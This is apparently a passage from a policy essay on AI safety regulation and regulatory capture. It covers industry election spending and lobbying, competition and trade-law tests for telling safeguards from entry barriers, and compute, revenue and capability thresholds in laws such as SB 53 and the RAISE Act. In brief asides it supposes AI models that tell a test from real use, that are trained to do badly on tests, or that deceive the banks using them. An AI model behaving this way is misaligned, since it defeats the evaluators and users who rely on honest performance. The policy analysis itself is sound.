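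The most expensive contest was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, a binding AI safety law, was a candidate. Leading the Future, a network with an OpenAI executive among its main donors, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a network with support from OpenAI's closest competitor, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. This pattern looks odd under the capture theory. Bores lost to an opponent who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the law.

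After that, the networks became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina, who lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the Democrats' victory made strong federal legislation much more likely. If so, the donors who wanted light rules may get stricter ones despite their spending.

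### Heavy rules, weak rules and the companies that want them

Companies can use their influence over regulation to make rules burdensome enough to exclude rivals, as Stigler expected, or to keep rules weak enough to spare themselves, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Until 2026, most of what large AI companies asked for would have kept rules weak.

OpenAI has been the least consistent. Altman's request for a licensing agency in May 2023 is the best early example of an incumbent asking for a barrier to entry. Yet OpenAI had already urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and it later opposed SB 1047 and asked for relief from state laws. It welcomed the RAISE Act only after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. From 2024 through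 2025, OpenAI acted much more like a company seeking weak rules than one seeking heavy ones. In 2026 it called for strict limits and common standards, which may be a real change, but these calls are too general to show whom a resulting law would burden.

Google and Meta also pushed for weaker rules in 2024 and 2025, directly or through trade groups. Google DeepMind joined the calls for strict limits in 2026. Nvidia's support for preemption fits its business, because it sells chips to developers of every size and would lose customers if rules drove some of them out. Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent. It announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation, and then did so.

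Anthropic is the strongest candidate for the other kind of capture. In 2024 it asked California for a lighter bill. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53. In 2026, after the release of its Mythos model, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. The timing looks suspicious, because Anthropic's demands became stricter as it grew from a challenger into the market leader. But its models also became much more dangerous over the same two years, and a company that sincerely feared them would have done the same. Anthropic also objected to an early draft of the RAISE Act partly because large fines for minor violations could threaten smaller companies, which is some evidence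 against a plan to exclude rivals.

Small companies seek favorable rules too. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, two of whom independently mentioned Mistral, a French developer much smaller than its American rivals. A former French minister who had joined Mistral lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the EU's AI Act. If the exempted models were dangerous, the exemption would have been regulatory capture by a challenger, even though it would have helped competition.

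### Why motives settle so little

In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Harrison (2025) quotes this approvingly in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect*, an article published by a venture capital firm. The question is a good one, but companies that want less regulation also have interests. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, recommends equal skepticism toward both and warns that people can abuse the accusation of capture like any other political argument. For example, Gage writes that Leading the Future's camp believes regulation entrenches incumbents, but one of the group's largest donors is the president of an incumbent.

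A company's support for a safety rule is stronger evidence that the rule is good when the rule would burden the company more than its rivals. Suppose half of all proposed safety rules are good, and an incumbent supports 60% of the good ones because it cares about safety and 50% of the bad ones because they would keep out rivals. Its support for a rule then raises the chance that the rule is good from 50% to only about 55%. Suppose also that half of the rules that would burden the incumbent more than its rivals are good. If it supports 30% of the good rules in this group and 5% of the bad ones, its support raises the chance to about 86%. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was closer to the first case, because the law mostly required things that Anthropic already did.

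A company can be right about a policy that serves its own interests. A single national law might well help startups that can't afford to follow dozens of different state laws, even though some of the richest people in the industry are paying to promote it. Sincere people can also propose rules that exclude competitors for no good reason. For example, a biologist who owns no AI shares but fears an epidemic might want even the weakest models to pass an expensive test. Amodei's proposal could stop Anthropic's own releases as well as its rivals'. As with any mandatory test, its effect on competition would depend on which models it covered and who paid for it.

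## Tests for telling a safeguard from an entry restriction

Long before AI, governments faced rules that protect the public but also shut out competitors. Competition officials, trade judges and constitutional courts each developed a test for judging such rules by what they do, regardless of what their supporters want. Nobody designed these tests for AI, but most of the questions they raise also apply to AI rules.

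### The OECD checklist

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on competition and public policy in 2019. The Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to OECD Council Recommendations in the area of Competition Policy* (2025) reproduces the text. Under the recommendation, governments should look closely at any policy that limits the number or range of firms, what firms may do, their incentives to compete, or the choices and information available to consumers. A policy "unduly restricts competition" if it restricts competition more than its public purpose requires, given the feasible alternatives and their cost. The government should then choose the alternative that is better for competition and still achieves the purpose.

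The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017) turns this advice into a checklist for officials with no training in economics. They look for warning signs, such as a license requirement, a large increase in the cost of entry, or easier terms for firms already in the market. If they find a serious one, they fully assess the rule and its alternatives.

In one well-known case, Greek law limited the shelf life of "fresh" milk to five days, which the OECD said kept out cheaper foreign milk. Greeks paid about 34% more for milk than other Europeans, according to To Vima's *OECD reports that Greek consumers pay 34% more for fresh milk* (2014). That April, Greece raised the limit to seven days despite opposition from its dairies. The price then rose, as The Press Project's *Reform fail* reported. A decade later, the Greek competition authority compared 18 countries and still found Greek milk among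 the most expensive, according to Millet News' *Milk remains an expensive commodity in Greece* (2024). Officials can use the checklist to identify a barrier, but not to measure how much of a high price the barrier explains.

It has another weakness when the people harmed aren't customers. One of its warning signs is a quality standard above the level that many well-informed customers would choose. That sign makes sense for milk, because the person who buys it usually drinks it. An AI developer's customers would bear little of the loss from an epidemic, so their preferences are a poor guide to how strict the safety standard should be.

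### Trade law and disguised restrictions

The World Trade Organization (WTO) faces a similar problem when a country blocks imports and says it is protecting health. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade allows restrictions that are "necessary" to protect life or health, but its opening clause forbids countries from applying them in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or that amounts to a disguised restriction on trade.

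Brazil banned imports of retreaded tires, which are used tires with a new tread. They wear out sooner than new tires, and piles of waste tires catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry disease. The European Communities complained in 2005, and the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled in 2007.

The Appellate Body first considered how much the ban contributed to health. Brazil argued that even a marginal contribution was enough, because it wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible. The Appellate Body disagreed and required a material contribution, since an import ban restricts trade as severely as any measure can. But it did not require Brazil to quantify that contribution. Nobody had estimated how many waste tires the ban would prevent, and the Appellate Body accepted a chain of reasoning whose steps the lower panel had checked against evidence. One step, for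 example, was that Brazil had factories able to retread its own used tires, which would otherwise have become waste.

The judges then compared the ban with alternatives. The Europeans proposed better collection, landfills, incineration and recycling. Brazil already had collection schemes, and the disposal methods either carried their own risks or could handle too few tires. The judges therefore found the ban necessary.

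Brazil still lost because it had exempted some tires imported from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, to comply with a Mercosur tribunal's ruling against the ban. The lower panel thought the exemption acceptable because few tires came in under it. The Appellate Body instead considered the reason for the unequal treatment and found that it had nothing to do with health. It also objected to imports of used tires that Brazilian courts had allowed, and Brazil had a year to comply, according to the US Trade Representative's case history, *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres*. Brazil could have complied by ending the exemptions and banning more tires. Similarly, a rule can treat every AI developer alike and still keep nearly all of them out.

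Article 2.2 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* prohibits product regulations that are "more trade-restrictive than necessary" to achieve a legitimate aim, taking account of the risks if the aim isn't achieved. It applies even to regulations that treat domestic and foreign goods equally. Four tobacco-exporting countries used this article to challenge Australia's 2011 requirement that cigarette packs carry no logos or brand images. *The WTO's Decision on Australia's Plain Packaging Tobacco Measures Explained* (Rieras, 2020) lists the alternatives these countries proposed: a minimum buying age of 21, a higher tobacco tax, better public campaigns, and official approval of each pack design.

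Australia won the tobacco case in 2020. The WTO's *Australia*, a summary of the case, explains that the lower panel was wrong to conclude that the alternatives would contribute less to public health. The mistake didn't change the result, because the alternatives weren't less restrictive of trade. The panel had counted lower tobacco imports as a restriction on trade, so a tax that reduced smoking as much as Australia's rules did would have been just as restrictive. This approach is a poor way to compare AI rules, because two rules might keep the same dangerous models off the market while one of them also drives away a dozen harmless competitors.

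### Proportionality

Many constitutional courts review restrictions for proportionality. They usually check that a measure has a legitimate aim and can advance it, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the benefit justifies the burden. A classic case is the German Federal Constitutional Court's 1958 pharmacy judgment. It concerned a Bavarian law that allowed a new pharmacy only if it was in the public interest and needed to secure the supply of medicines, so a fully qualified pharmacist could be turned away.

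The court separated three levels of restriction. The mildest regulates how people practice an occupation. The next requires a personal qualification, such as a degree. The most severe sets a condition that applicants can do nothing to meet, such as a cap on the number of pharmacies based on an area's need. Legislators may move up a level only if they can show that milder rules very probably won't control the danger. A restriction at the top level must prevent "provable or highly probable serious risks" to an extremely important public interest. The Bavarian law failed this test. Juraexamen.info's *Drei-Stufen-Theorie* reproduces the court's conclusion that, for pharmacies, only freedom from restrictions at this level was compatible with the constitution.

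For AI, the mildest level of regulation might be a duty to report accidents, the middle one a safety test that any developer can take, and the most severe a fixed number of licenses. Legislators who propose a limit on licenses should have to explain why the safety test isn't enough.

### Six questions

The checklist, the trade rules and the courts' methods overlap a great deal. For AI rules, they lead to these questions:

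1. Which harm does the measure prevent, and by what route? Supporters should be able to trace each step from the rule to the harm, as Brazil did from imported tires to mosquitoes. A test of a model's knowledge of biology does nothing to stop it from breaking into a hospital's computers.

2. Does the duty follow the hazard, or the firm's identity and business model? The OECD found that only incumbents could get permission to run long-distance express buses in Portugal, which is plainly a rule about identity. A business model can sometimes affect the danger, since a developer can withdraw a closed model but not copies of an open-weight one. Any difference in treatment should depend on a difference of that kind.

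3. Can a newcomer comply, and at what cost? Some Portuguese ports required every towing company to have enough tugboats for the largest ships, though such ships rarely came, and the OECD suggested letting companies share equipment. It also matters what sort of newcomer one has in mind. Research that the OECD cites found that new firms with new plants failed seven to eight times as often as established firms that built a plant to enter another line of business. A rule that Google could easily satisfy in a new market might still stop a startup.

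4. Who decides, and do they gain from refusing? The OECD's recommendation calls for regulators to be suitably separate from the industry they regulate.

5. Would a less excluding measure protect as well? Mexico required inspectors to check every imported lot of meat. The OECD recommended choosing lots by risk, including each exporter's record, and estimated the benefit at between 33 million and 254 million pesos. Regulators could choose AI models for testing in a similar way, but newcomers have no record, so relying on past compliance alone would favor incumbents.

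6. Can a firm appeal the decision, and does the rule expire or get reviewed? The OECD recommends an end date for new exceptions to competition law. The same precaution suits AI rules, because the technology changes quickly.

The answers don't add up to a score. A rule with no believable way to reduce harm isn't a safeguard, even if its procedures are fair and its fees are low. If a rule's only fault is its cost to newcomers, a subsidy may be enough to fix it.

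### One test, two rules

Suppose a country wants to stop the release of models that would give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It considers two rules based on the same laboratory test, which costs $4 million. Under the first, a public agency runs the test and publishes its criteria, and no developer pays more than 0.5% of its yearly revenue. Under the second, three leading developers write the criteria and run the process.

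| Question | Agency's rule | Leading developers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and route | Blocks models that would help a novice make a biological weapon | The same |
| Hazard or identity | Covers any model that does well on a free screening test | Covers all outside developers' models, while the three leaders test their own |
| Cost to a newcomer with $50 million in revenue | $250,000, or 0.5% of revenue | $4 million, or 8% of revenue, plus the cost of guessing at unpublished criteria |
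| Who decides | Officials with no financial stake in any developer | Employees of the three leading developers |
| Less excluding measure | No obvious one | The agency's rule |
| Appeal and review | Appeal to an independent panel; expires after three years unless legislators renew it | Neither |

A safeguard and an entry restriction could both block the same dangerous model, so blocking it wouldn't show which kind of rule was in place. The difference is clearer with a model that is probably safe. Suppose a newcomer's model would be worth $40 million to its users and would cost the leading developers $30 million in profit. Testers think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will cause an epidemic costing $50 billion, so the expected harm is $5 million. An agency that weighs the users' benefit against the expected harm approves the model. A committee that cares only about its members' profits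 refuses it, and would refuse it even if there were no danger. The committee also has a reason to be lenient with its members' models, so its rule could be worse for safety as well as for competition.

The leading developers have useful technical knowledge, and an agency without its own experts would probably copy their criteria. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, partly to reduce this dependence. The agency could also take developers' advice without giving them a vote, which would avoid some of the competition-law problems of rivals writing a standard together.

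If the agency publishes its criteria, developers could train models to pass the test without making them any safer. The agency can publish what counts as a dangerous result and how it measures one, but keep the individual test questions secret. Its officials may also be too cautious, even though they have no money at stake, because the public is much more likely to blame them for an epidemic than for blocking a useful model. A right to appeal and a firm deadline for decisions would help correct that bias.

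### When exclusion is the safeguard

Some measures protect the public by limiting who holds a capability. In the United States, for example, a laboratory must register with the government before it can keep certain dangerous pathogens, and the people who handle them must pass a security check. Equal access would defeat the purpose of such a measure, so the useful questions are whether the hazard is real and whether the measure excludes more people than it must.

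Whether an AI model poses a real hazard depends on its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow. If anyone can download a model that finds certain software flaws, restricting access to another model that finds the same flaws protects almost nobody. Marginal risk is also a central issue in the dispute over releasing model weights.

There can be a good reason to keep the circle small. Suppose each holder has a yearly chance q of losing control of the capability, and that losses at different holders are independent. With n holders, the chance of at least one loss is

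1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.5%, ten holders give a yearly chance of about 5%, and a hundred give about 39%. But if strict security reduces q to 0.05%, a hundred holders also give about 5%. A government that limits the number of holders should therefore explain why it can't admit more on condition that they meet a security standard.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an extreme case. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and no other country can join them by being careful. By contrast, a new US laboratory can qualify to hold dangerous pathogens. Although the treaty's cutoff appears to protect incumbents, it is defensible because every additional nuclear-armed state adds the danger that its government may use the bomb on purpose, which good security can't remove. Someone who wants to limit AI development to a similarly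 fixed group would have to show that another careful developer adds a comparable danger.

In April 2026 Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to chosen partners. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that supplies AI to application firms and also competes with them. In its model, restricting a stronger tier of AI to a few partners gives the company a more durable advantage than offering rivals slower service, because competition among ordinary models doesn't erode that advantage. The advantage grows with the gap in capability and the exclusivity of the partnership. This is a theoretical result about incentives, and doesn't show that Anthropic's restriction went further than safety required. One test is whether a competitor with equally good security could get access on the same terms.

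Any such restriction on access also needs a review date. Open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones within months, so a restriction that is well justified in April may protect very little by the fall, unless the hazard comes from an ability open models still lack.

### Who has to prove what

There is often too little evidence to answer these questions with confidence. The result then depends on who bears the burden of proof, and there are two defensible ways to assign it.

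Under the first test, the state must prove that an exclusion is necessary, as the German Federal Constitutional Court required. The burden falls on the state because anyone can describe a possible catastrophe, and a newcomer can't prove that its model will never contribute to one. If doubt were always enough to justify a restriction, incumbents would also have a strong incentive to create it.

The other answer is that the state may act before it has proof, and objectors must show that a milder measure would work. The European Court of Justice (2009) came close to this in a case on rules that allowed only pharmacists to run pharmacies. It held that a state could take the view that owners from outside the profession might evade rules protecting their pharmacists' independence. It also held that compulsory insurance wouldn't protect patients as well, because it wouldn't necessarily stop an owner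 from pressuring staff. The restriction was milder than Bavaria's, since a person can train as a pharmacist but can't change how many pharmacies a town needs. Still, the court let the state act on a risk without waiting for milder rules to fail.

The German standard suited pharmacies, because legislators could correct a mistake there before it did much damage. It is too strict for a possible epidemic. A 2% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people is far from "highly probable", but it amounts to an average of 20,000 deaths a year. But a standard that any imaginable catastrophe could satisfy would allow almost any restriction, including many that do no good.

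The WTO's approach divides the burden more sensibly. The government must first show, with numbers or tested reasoning, that its measure is likely to make a material difference. The challenger then proposes an alternative, and the government can respond that it would protect less well or cost too much. But challengers at the WTO are governments, whereas a small AI developer may be unable to pay for such a case, and a company that the rule prevented from starting can't bring one. A competition authority should therefore look for alternatives on these companies' behalf while legislators are drafting the rule, which fits the OECD's advice to involve competition officials early.

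How much proof a rule needs can also depend on how long it lasts. Limited evidence of a grave danger may justify requiring tests for two or three years, but renewal should require better evidence, some of which the tests will have produced. Finding older models harmless won't settle whether newer ones are safe, so legislators should specify in the original rule which findings would justify ending it, before anyone has a stake in how to interpret the results.

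## Size thresholds: which developers and models the rules cover

The main laws on frontier AI all use a threshold based on training compute, revenue or spending, and require much less of developers below it. A high threshold is the simplest way to keep a safety rule from shutting out small competitors. The thresholds now in law do this fairly well, but they are much worse at identifying dangerous models.

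### How a compute threshold works

Developers usually estimate training compute with the formula

C ≈ 6 × N × D

for N weights, also called parameters, and D training tokens. The 6 is a count of operations. For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Many recent models use only some of their weights on any one token, and for them N counts only the active ones.

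Suppose a developer plans a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The estimate is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is more than twice the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but about a quarter of California's, which is 10²⁶. The developer would need to train on about 83 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold with the same number of active parameters.

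The formula covers only pretraining. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program strengthens whatever earns a high score. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that this later training once took about 1% of training compute, and that industry observers put it at 10% to 20% by 2025. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining stays below California's threshold if later training makes up 1% of the total, but crosses it if the share is 20%.

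Developers often restart a failed training run from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether the lost work counts toward the threshold. It is also unclear whether they must count the compute used to have one model write training text for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers near a threshold to choose whichever answers keep them under it. Regulators would then have to audit training records just to learn which developers the rules cover, which would cost both regulators and developers money without making any model safer.

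### What developers above the line must do

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of some open-weight models have lighter duties. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

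California, New York and Illinois define the developers they cover almost identically. A "frontier developer" trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It must publish a short report on each new model, covering matters such as intended uses, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does about them and how it secures unreleased weights.

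The states differ mainly in what they added. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar filing every year. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor annually, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first such mandate in any state. The audit requirement starts in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

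In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would divide developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers below. The table uses the July version of the bill, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill.

| Measure | Size test | Main duties | Maximum fine | Developers covered |
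|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, prevent theft | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | More than under the US laws, since the line is ten times lower |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Probably five to ten with full duties |
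| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same, but with 72 hours to report incidents, plus a filing and a share of costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Probably five to ten with full duties |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Probably five to ten with full duties |
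| FRONTIER Act, base tier | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Report on each new model; report incidents | $1 million per violation per day | Not known |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Safety framework, registration, yearly audit | $1 million per violation per day | Not known |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body | $1 million per violation per day | About five |

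The figure for the top federal tier comes from *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill. The states' figure of five to ten is inferred from two estimates. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that five to ten US firms were at the frontier in 2025, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five in June 2026. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that file, so an actual count should soon replace the inferred figure.

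Two other federal proposals from late 2026 go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and that the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would all let the government block dangerous models. Where a threshold falls matters much more under these bills than under SB 53, because writing a report is far easier for a developer than recovering from a ban.

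### How well thresholds protect small developers

California's legislature said it wanted to monitor frontier AI "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and SB 53 mostly achieves this. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model for hospitals has no duties under SB 53, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used 10²⁶ FLOP. Even a startup that trains a frontier model from scratch is exempt from the law's fines, which apply only to large developers. New York and Illinois limit their fines in the same way.

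The $500 million revenue threshold also gives developers less reason to limit their growth than a lower threshold would. At a 15% profit margin, a $5 million compliance cost is about a third of profit for a firm with $100 million in revenue, but less than 7% for one with $500 million. A developer near the higher threshold is therefore unlikely to stop growing to avoid that cost.

The way New York and Illinois recover their costs could undo a little of this. Both charge large developers "pro rata" shares without specifying the basis. If an office costs $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each pays $2 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold and 0.005% for one with $40 billion. Splitting the bill in proportion to revenue would make the percentage equal for all developers without reducing safety.

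Exempting small firms also helps regulators. Few officials understand frontier models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule covering too many developers would divert those officials from the greatest risks. A government body could not assess a hundred labs itself, but it could assess about five, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors, as the Institute for Security and Technology suggests.

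The usual objection to a fixed compute threshold is that it covers more developers every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number grows partly because computing gets cheaper. If the price of a FLOP fell by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $34 million in three years, and many more firms could afford it.

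This objection to the state laws is weaker than it looks. The forecast counts models, and one developer can release several a year. A newcomer that crosses the compute threshold also has to produce only short reports until its revenue passes $500 million. The objection is stronger against the EU's threshold, which is lower and has no revenue test. It would be stronger still against the proposal in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would require models above a compute threshold to pass outside testing for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. If that threshold stayed fixed while computing got cheaper, smaller and smaller firms would have to pay for those tests.

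### Why compute is a weak measure of danger

Legislators picked 10²⁶ FLOP to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models become especially dangerous at that point. They accept that laws often have to use proxies, but think this one is getting worse.

One reason is that developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026 would take 4 × 10²⁵ in 2028. Its developer would then have no duties under SB 53, although the model would be just as capable. The public would be as safe as before only if defenses had improved in the meantime.

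Models can also gain ability after training. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. Other developers soon adopted the method. OpenAI's much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and math, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. Someone can also run dozens of small models together, each doing part of a task, and a threshold on a single model's training compute would not account for their combined ability.

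A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer needs much less compute than the stronger model did, and the law doesn't add the stronger model's compute to the total. New York's original bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute and, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, distilled models that cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model, which has neither test. The change made it easier to comply with both states' laws, but it again allowed developers to use distillation to stay below the threshold.

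These weaknesses matter less for the most powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any compute threshold set today, and a rule that reaches those models covers the abilities people understand least. The gap in coverage is among cheaper models that match the best models of a year or two earlier. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that such models, or those of smaller companies, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

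### Thresholds based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead of the model, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current year. They offer the figure as an illustration. They do not specify the duties, which could range from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants.

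The proposal rests on a comparison between how banks and drugs are regulated. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. A bank's carelessness can quickly make a sound product risky, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Frontier developers resemble banks in this respect. A rival state might steal a secret training method, an employee might sabotage internal systems, or the developer might use an unreleased model recklessly in its own work. Rules that apply only to a released model would miss all of these risks.

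An entity-based law also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, so a law that requires a report on each new one invites disputes about which changes count. A covered developer could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found in its models.

A $1 billion spending threshold poses very little risk to competition. No ordinary startup spends close to that much, and a firm already spending $990 million has little reason to stop there to avoid some paperwork. A developer might try to split its spending among several companies, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat such companies as one, and the split would be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier.

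The harder problem is choosing which feature of the developer to measure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 federal draft, set a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that under revenue-only thresholds, a lab with plenty of capital but no sales could train frontier models and have no obligations. According to the post, the FRONTIER Act fixes this because its base tier has no revenue test. At least in the July version, however, a lab that had spent $5 billion but earned only $40 million would still not need a safety framework or an audit, because the large tier requires revenue as well as spending. Spending alone would be the better test, since a model can be stolen or misused before it earns anything.

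A spending test can also miss harmful models. If dangerous abilities become cheap, a small developer could release such a model after spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

### Thresholds based on capability or use

A law could cover any model that can do something dangerous, rather than rely on proxies. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act takes this approach, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill would give the federal government access to covered models for testing but would not require its approval before release.

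A capability threshold tracks the hazard more closely than any other kind. But a model has to be tested to learn whether the law covers it, so developers of harmless models can end up paying for tests too. The threshold also discourages developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since they don't have to report what they haven't found. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful while the public relies on developers for most of its information about risks. They add that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A free screening test run by a public agency would address the cost and some of the incentive, but it would still be unreliable for models that can distinguish a test from real use.

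The last option is to regulate what people do with AI. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required plans and impact assessments from companies that develop, distribute or use AI in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. It exempted small businesses, but its definition of a decision was very broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Such a law spares model developers at first but raises costs for their customers. A large company with a legal department can bear those costs more easily than a mid-sized one.

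Regulating use works best for harms that officials can foresee in a particular setting, such as unfair loan decisions. It does little to prevent a catastrophe, because someone planning a biological attack won't file an impact assessment, and a bank that uses a deceptive model has no good way to detect the deception.

The table compares the four kinds of threshold using the test questions on hazard, cost to newcomers and review.

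| Threshold | Who bears the burden | How to evade it | How it does on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Anyone who trains a large model, with or without revenue | Stay just below the line, distill a stronger model, or rely on reasoning at run time | Follows the hazard loosely; cheap to check in advance; needs frequent review |
| Developer's revenue or spending | The largest developers | Divide the firm, or delay sales if the test is revenue | Very light on newcomers; misses dangerous models from small developers; ages slowly |
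| Measured capability | Anyone whose model might be dangerous | Avoid testing, or train the model to do badly on the test | Follows the hazard closely; costly for newcomers unless the public pays; needs a right to appeal |
| Use | Businesses that use AI, and developers indirectly | Describe the decision as a human one, or ignore the law | Suits familiar harms; has little effect on theft or deliberate misuse; can burden thousands of firms |

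The thresholds work better in combination, with each attached to the duties it suits. Spending is a good trigger for security, incident reporting and a safety framework, because those duties concern how a developer runs its business. A duty to withhold a model should depend on what that model can do. To find models that may need to be withheld, a government could offer free screening above a fairly low compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, and require expensive tests only for models that score worryingly high on dangerous capabilities.

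Any threshold written into law will also need updating. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can verify them. All three considerations favor compute and revenue over capability. The department must also keep the definitions aimed at the frontier, so even a perfect update would leave out a dangerous model that had fallen behind it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also make it easier to narrow coverage than to widen it. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, which would exempt smaller developers as computing gets cheaper, but lowering a threshold would require a new act of Congress.

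## Testing and government approval before release

A threshold determines which developers a law covers, but the law must also specify what they have to do before releasing a model. It may require them only to publish a report, or it may require them to pass a test or get the government's permission. Testing and permission can keep a dangerous model from the public, which a report can't do, but they also let an official or auditor delay a competitor's harmless model.

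### Disclosure, testing, blocking and licensing

Under a disclosure law, a developer publishes what it knows about its model and decides when to release it. Mandatory testing adds an outside examiner. A government with blocking power can stop a release, but the developer doesn't need permission first. Under a licensing law, the developer needs the government's approval before it releases a model or, if the license covers development, before it trains one.

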